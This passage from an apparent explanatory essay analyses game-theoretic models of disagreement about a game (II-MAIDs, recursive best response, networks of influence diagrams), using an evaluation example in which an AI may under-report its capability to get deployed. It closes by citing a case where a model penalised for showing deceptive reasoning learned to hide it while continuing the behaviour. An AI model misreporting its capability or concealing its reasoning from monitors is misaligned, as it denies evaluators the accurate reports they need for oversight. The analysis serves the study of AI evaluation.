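The probabilities must satisfy a coherence condition, which ensures that players know their own beliefs. Write P_i[S] for player i's probabilities when the subjective MAID S is correct. The condition is

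P_i[S] gives probability 1 to the set {S′ : P_i[S′] = P_i[S]}

Player i may be wrong about the game and about the other players, but considers possible only versions of the game in which player i has the same beliefs as in reality.

A common prior would require much more. There would have to be a single distribution p over the subjective MAIDs such that, for every player i and every S′,

p(S′) = Σ P_i[S](S′) × p(S), summed over S

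The AI gives the honesty test a probability of zero in both rows of the table, so p must also give it zero. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that the example has no common prior. Strictly, a prior that puts all its weight on the capability test satisfies their equation. Their conclusion also requires the prior to give some probability to the game the players are really in.

They also quote a textbook's remark that, among all possible combinations of beliefs, those with a common prior form "a set of measure zero". Beliefs picked at random would therefore almost never be consistent with a common prior. Real players do not pick their beliefs at random, so the remark supports not assuming a common prior more than it supports thinking that large disagreements are normal.

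Other recent research examines games in which players have no common prior. *Data as Commodity* (2025) models a market for information that depends on traders having different priors. Each trader sees the game as fair. If they had a common prior, less informed traders would expect to lose to better informed ones and would demand compensation. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) links inconsistent beliefs to risk aversion and shows how to replace such beliefs with a common prior and suitable attitudes to risk. If a model with inconsistent beliefs and a model with risk aversion predict the same choices, an analyst who sees only the choices can't tell whether a player disagrees about the game or dislikes risk.

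### Equilibria that exclude almost nothing

An II-MAID still has a Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many subjective MAIDs and options and every player has perfect recall. Foxabbott and colleagues prove this by showing that II-MAIDs are equivalent to a kind of game tree without a common prior. But their equilibrium requires only that each player's strategy be a best response given that player's own beliefs about the game, so players need not expect one another to act sensibly.

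In the evaluation, the human's strategy must specify what she would do in both versions of the test. She is certain that she is not running a capability test, so her plan for that version cannot affect her expected payoff, and any plan for it is a best response. But the AI's expectations depend entirely on that plan. Foxabbott and colleagues give an equilibrium in which the human would act at random in the capability test, although the AI has no reason to expect this.

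The problem goes further than their example. If the human plans to deploy only after a high report on the capability test, the AI's best response is to always report high. If she plans to ignore the report, every way of reporting is a best response. All four of the AI's deterministic rules (honest, always low, always high and always false) therefore belong to some Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium can't be used to predict what the AI will report. The AI's choice of rule matters to both sides. An AI that always reported high would be lying in nine cases out of ten, and the average payoffs would be −0.8 for the AI and 0.1 for the human.

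Harsanyi required every type of player to choose a best response. This removes some of these equilibria and does not depend on a common prior. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for finite game trees, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) studies more general sets of types. Under this requirement, the human would have to act sensibly in the capability test too, which rules out honest reporting and constant lying there. But always reporting high and always reporting low would both remain equilibria. A human who expected a high report every time would learn nothing from it and would deploy the AI for the same expected payoff of 0.4.

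*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes another test, an equilibrium that must hold in every player's version of the game at once. No strategies pass that test here, because however the AI reports, the human's best response differs between the two versions.

### Solving from the bottom of the tree

Foxabbott and colleagues replace equilibrium with recursive best response, which works on a belief tree of limited depth. At the lowest level, a player treats everyone else's strategy as fixed, which leaves an ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker. The analyst finds that player's best strategy, writes it into the network one level up, and deletes the beliefs that produced it. The analyst repeats this up the tree until every player in the correct network has a strategy.

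For the evaluation, they use a tree with three levels. At the bottom, they suppose that the AI thinks the human expects honest reports.

1. In a capability test with honest reports, the human would get 1 by deploying after a low report and −5 by deploying after a high one. She would deploy only after a low report.
2. The AI expects her to follow that rule, so it always reports low.
3. The real human foresees this. She also sees the AI's capability, so she deploys it only if the report is true.

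This gives the average payoffs of 0.8 and 0.9 in the earlier table. Each player chooses a best response to its own beliefs and expects the other player to respond sensibly to the beliefs it thinks that player holds. The procedure resembles level-k reasoning, except that the players may also disagree about the game itself.

The method needs an assumption called open-mindedness. For each observation a player might have to act on, the player must give positive probability to some version of the game in which that observation can arise. Otherwise there are no beliefs from which to calculate the player's best response.

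### Networks of influence diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) presents an earlier method for analysing such disagreements. A network of influence diagrams (NID) is a graph whose nodes, called blocks, are MAIDs, each representing one way of seeing the situation. Additional chance nodes inside a block give the probability that a player uses another block to make a particular decision. The blocks may refer to one another in a circle, as in "I think that you think that I think".

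A NID also separates what a player should do from what the player actually does. Suppose an inspector's best response is to check every container, but fatigue makes him skip one in ten. His best-response strategy is to check with probability 1, and his actually played strategy is to check with probability 0.9. Other players respond to the strategy he actually plays. To solve a NID, the analyst converts all the blocks into one large MAID and finds a Nash equilibrium of it.

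Gal and Pfeffer tested the idea on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees breaking even on average, but it never exploits an opponent's habits. Their program, playing as Bob, instead considered several ways in which his opponent Alice might be thinking. Suppose her past moves suggest that she will play rock next:

- If Alice simply follows her habit, she plays rock, and Bob should play paper.
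- If she expects Bob to predict rock and play paper, she plays scissors, and Bob should play rock.
- If she expects Bob to have thought of that and to play rock, she plays paper, and Bob should play scissors.

Further steps only repeat the same three moves, so the chain can stop there. After each round, the program revised its probabilities for these ways of thinking and chose its best response.

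The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best programs from an earlier competition, and won every match. But Gal and Pfeffer had switched off a feature of the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, that made it play the safe random strategy whenever it was losing. They had also limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, although their program used only four. The results are good evidence that the program could infer its opponents' reasoning, but they do not show that it would have beaten the original Iocaine Powder. A tester who meets an AI once also has far less to learn from than a player with 3,000 rounds.

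Foxabbott and colleagues write that NIDs assume a common prior over types, which their own method drops. Gal and Pfeffer's paper, however, sets out to relax that assumption. In one of its examples, a baseball manager is certain that a runner is slow but assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other manager believing the runner is fast. Neither manager has private information that would explain the difference.

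The evaluation also seems to fit in a NID with two blocks, one for each version of the test. A NID's equilibrium requires a best response in every block, so the human would act sensibly in the AI's version, but the equilibrium in which the AI always reports high would remain. The more important difference between the two models is therefore how analysts solve them. Recursive best response gives one prediction by starting from an assumption about what a player expects at the bottom of the tree.

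Vonk and colleagues adapt the causal Bayesian game, a model in which players have private probabilities over several networks. In a causal Bayesian game, one player's decision cannot influence another's, so the model could not represent a human who responds to the AI's report.

### Where the tree stops

The assumption at the bottom of the tree can determine the prediction. Suppose the AI thinks the human expects its report to be a coin toss instead of the truth. She would learn nothing from either report and would deploy after both, for an expected payoff of 0.4. The AI would have no reason to prefer one report to the other, so the method could not predict whether it would be honest. Foxabbott and colleagues justify their starting point by suggesting that the AI may think the human expects honesty by default, which is plausible but not supported by the method itself.

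The prediction also depends on the depth of the tree. If the probability of high capability is 0.1, adding two more levels of reasoning does not change the prediction, because a human who expects the AI always to report low still deploys it. If the probability is 0.2, the three-level tree still predicts that the AI will always report low. But in a tree with two more levels, the AI realises that the human expects this and that her expected payoff from deploying after a low report would be 0.8 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2, so she would refuse. If she also took a high report at face value, she would refuse after that too, and the AI would no longer have a reason to hide its capability.

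Results from game theory suggest that this sensitivity extends beyond this example. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review, cites the "email game", in which any finite number of steps of "I know that you know" leads to a different outcome from common knowledge. It also reports that if payoffs can vary enough, any action that rational players might have taken can become the only one they would take after a small change in beliefs far along this chain. An analyst therefore can't assume that the levels left out of a tree are too remote to matter.

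Trencsenyi and colleagues limit their own account of hypergames to three levels because people seldom reason further, but that is little evidence of how far an AI system would reason. In the 49 studies they reviewed, practical applications often used simplified versions of hypergame theory.

The number of beliefs to specify also grows quickly. If a Defender considers three networks that the attacker might have in mind, three that he might attribute to her in each case, and three more for each of those at the next level, she needs 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 networks and a probability for each branch. A fourth level would add another 81. Many of the networks may differ by only a few numbers, but she still has to judge how likely each is.

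Evidence for such judgments is scarce when the opponent is a hostile state. An AI's written reasoning gives an evaluator more evidence, as the Claude 3.7 transcript shows, but it may not stay reliable. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which developers penalised an OpenAI model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide the signs of that reasoning but continued the behaviour.
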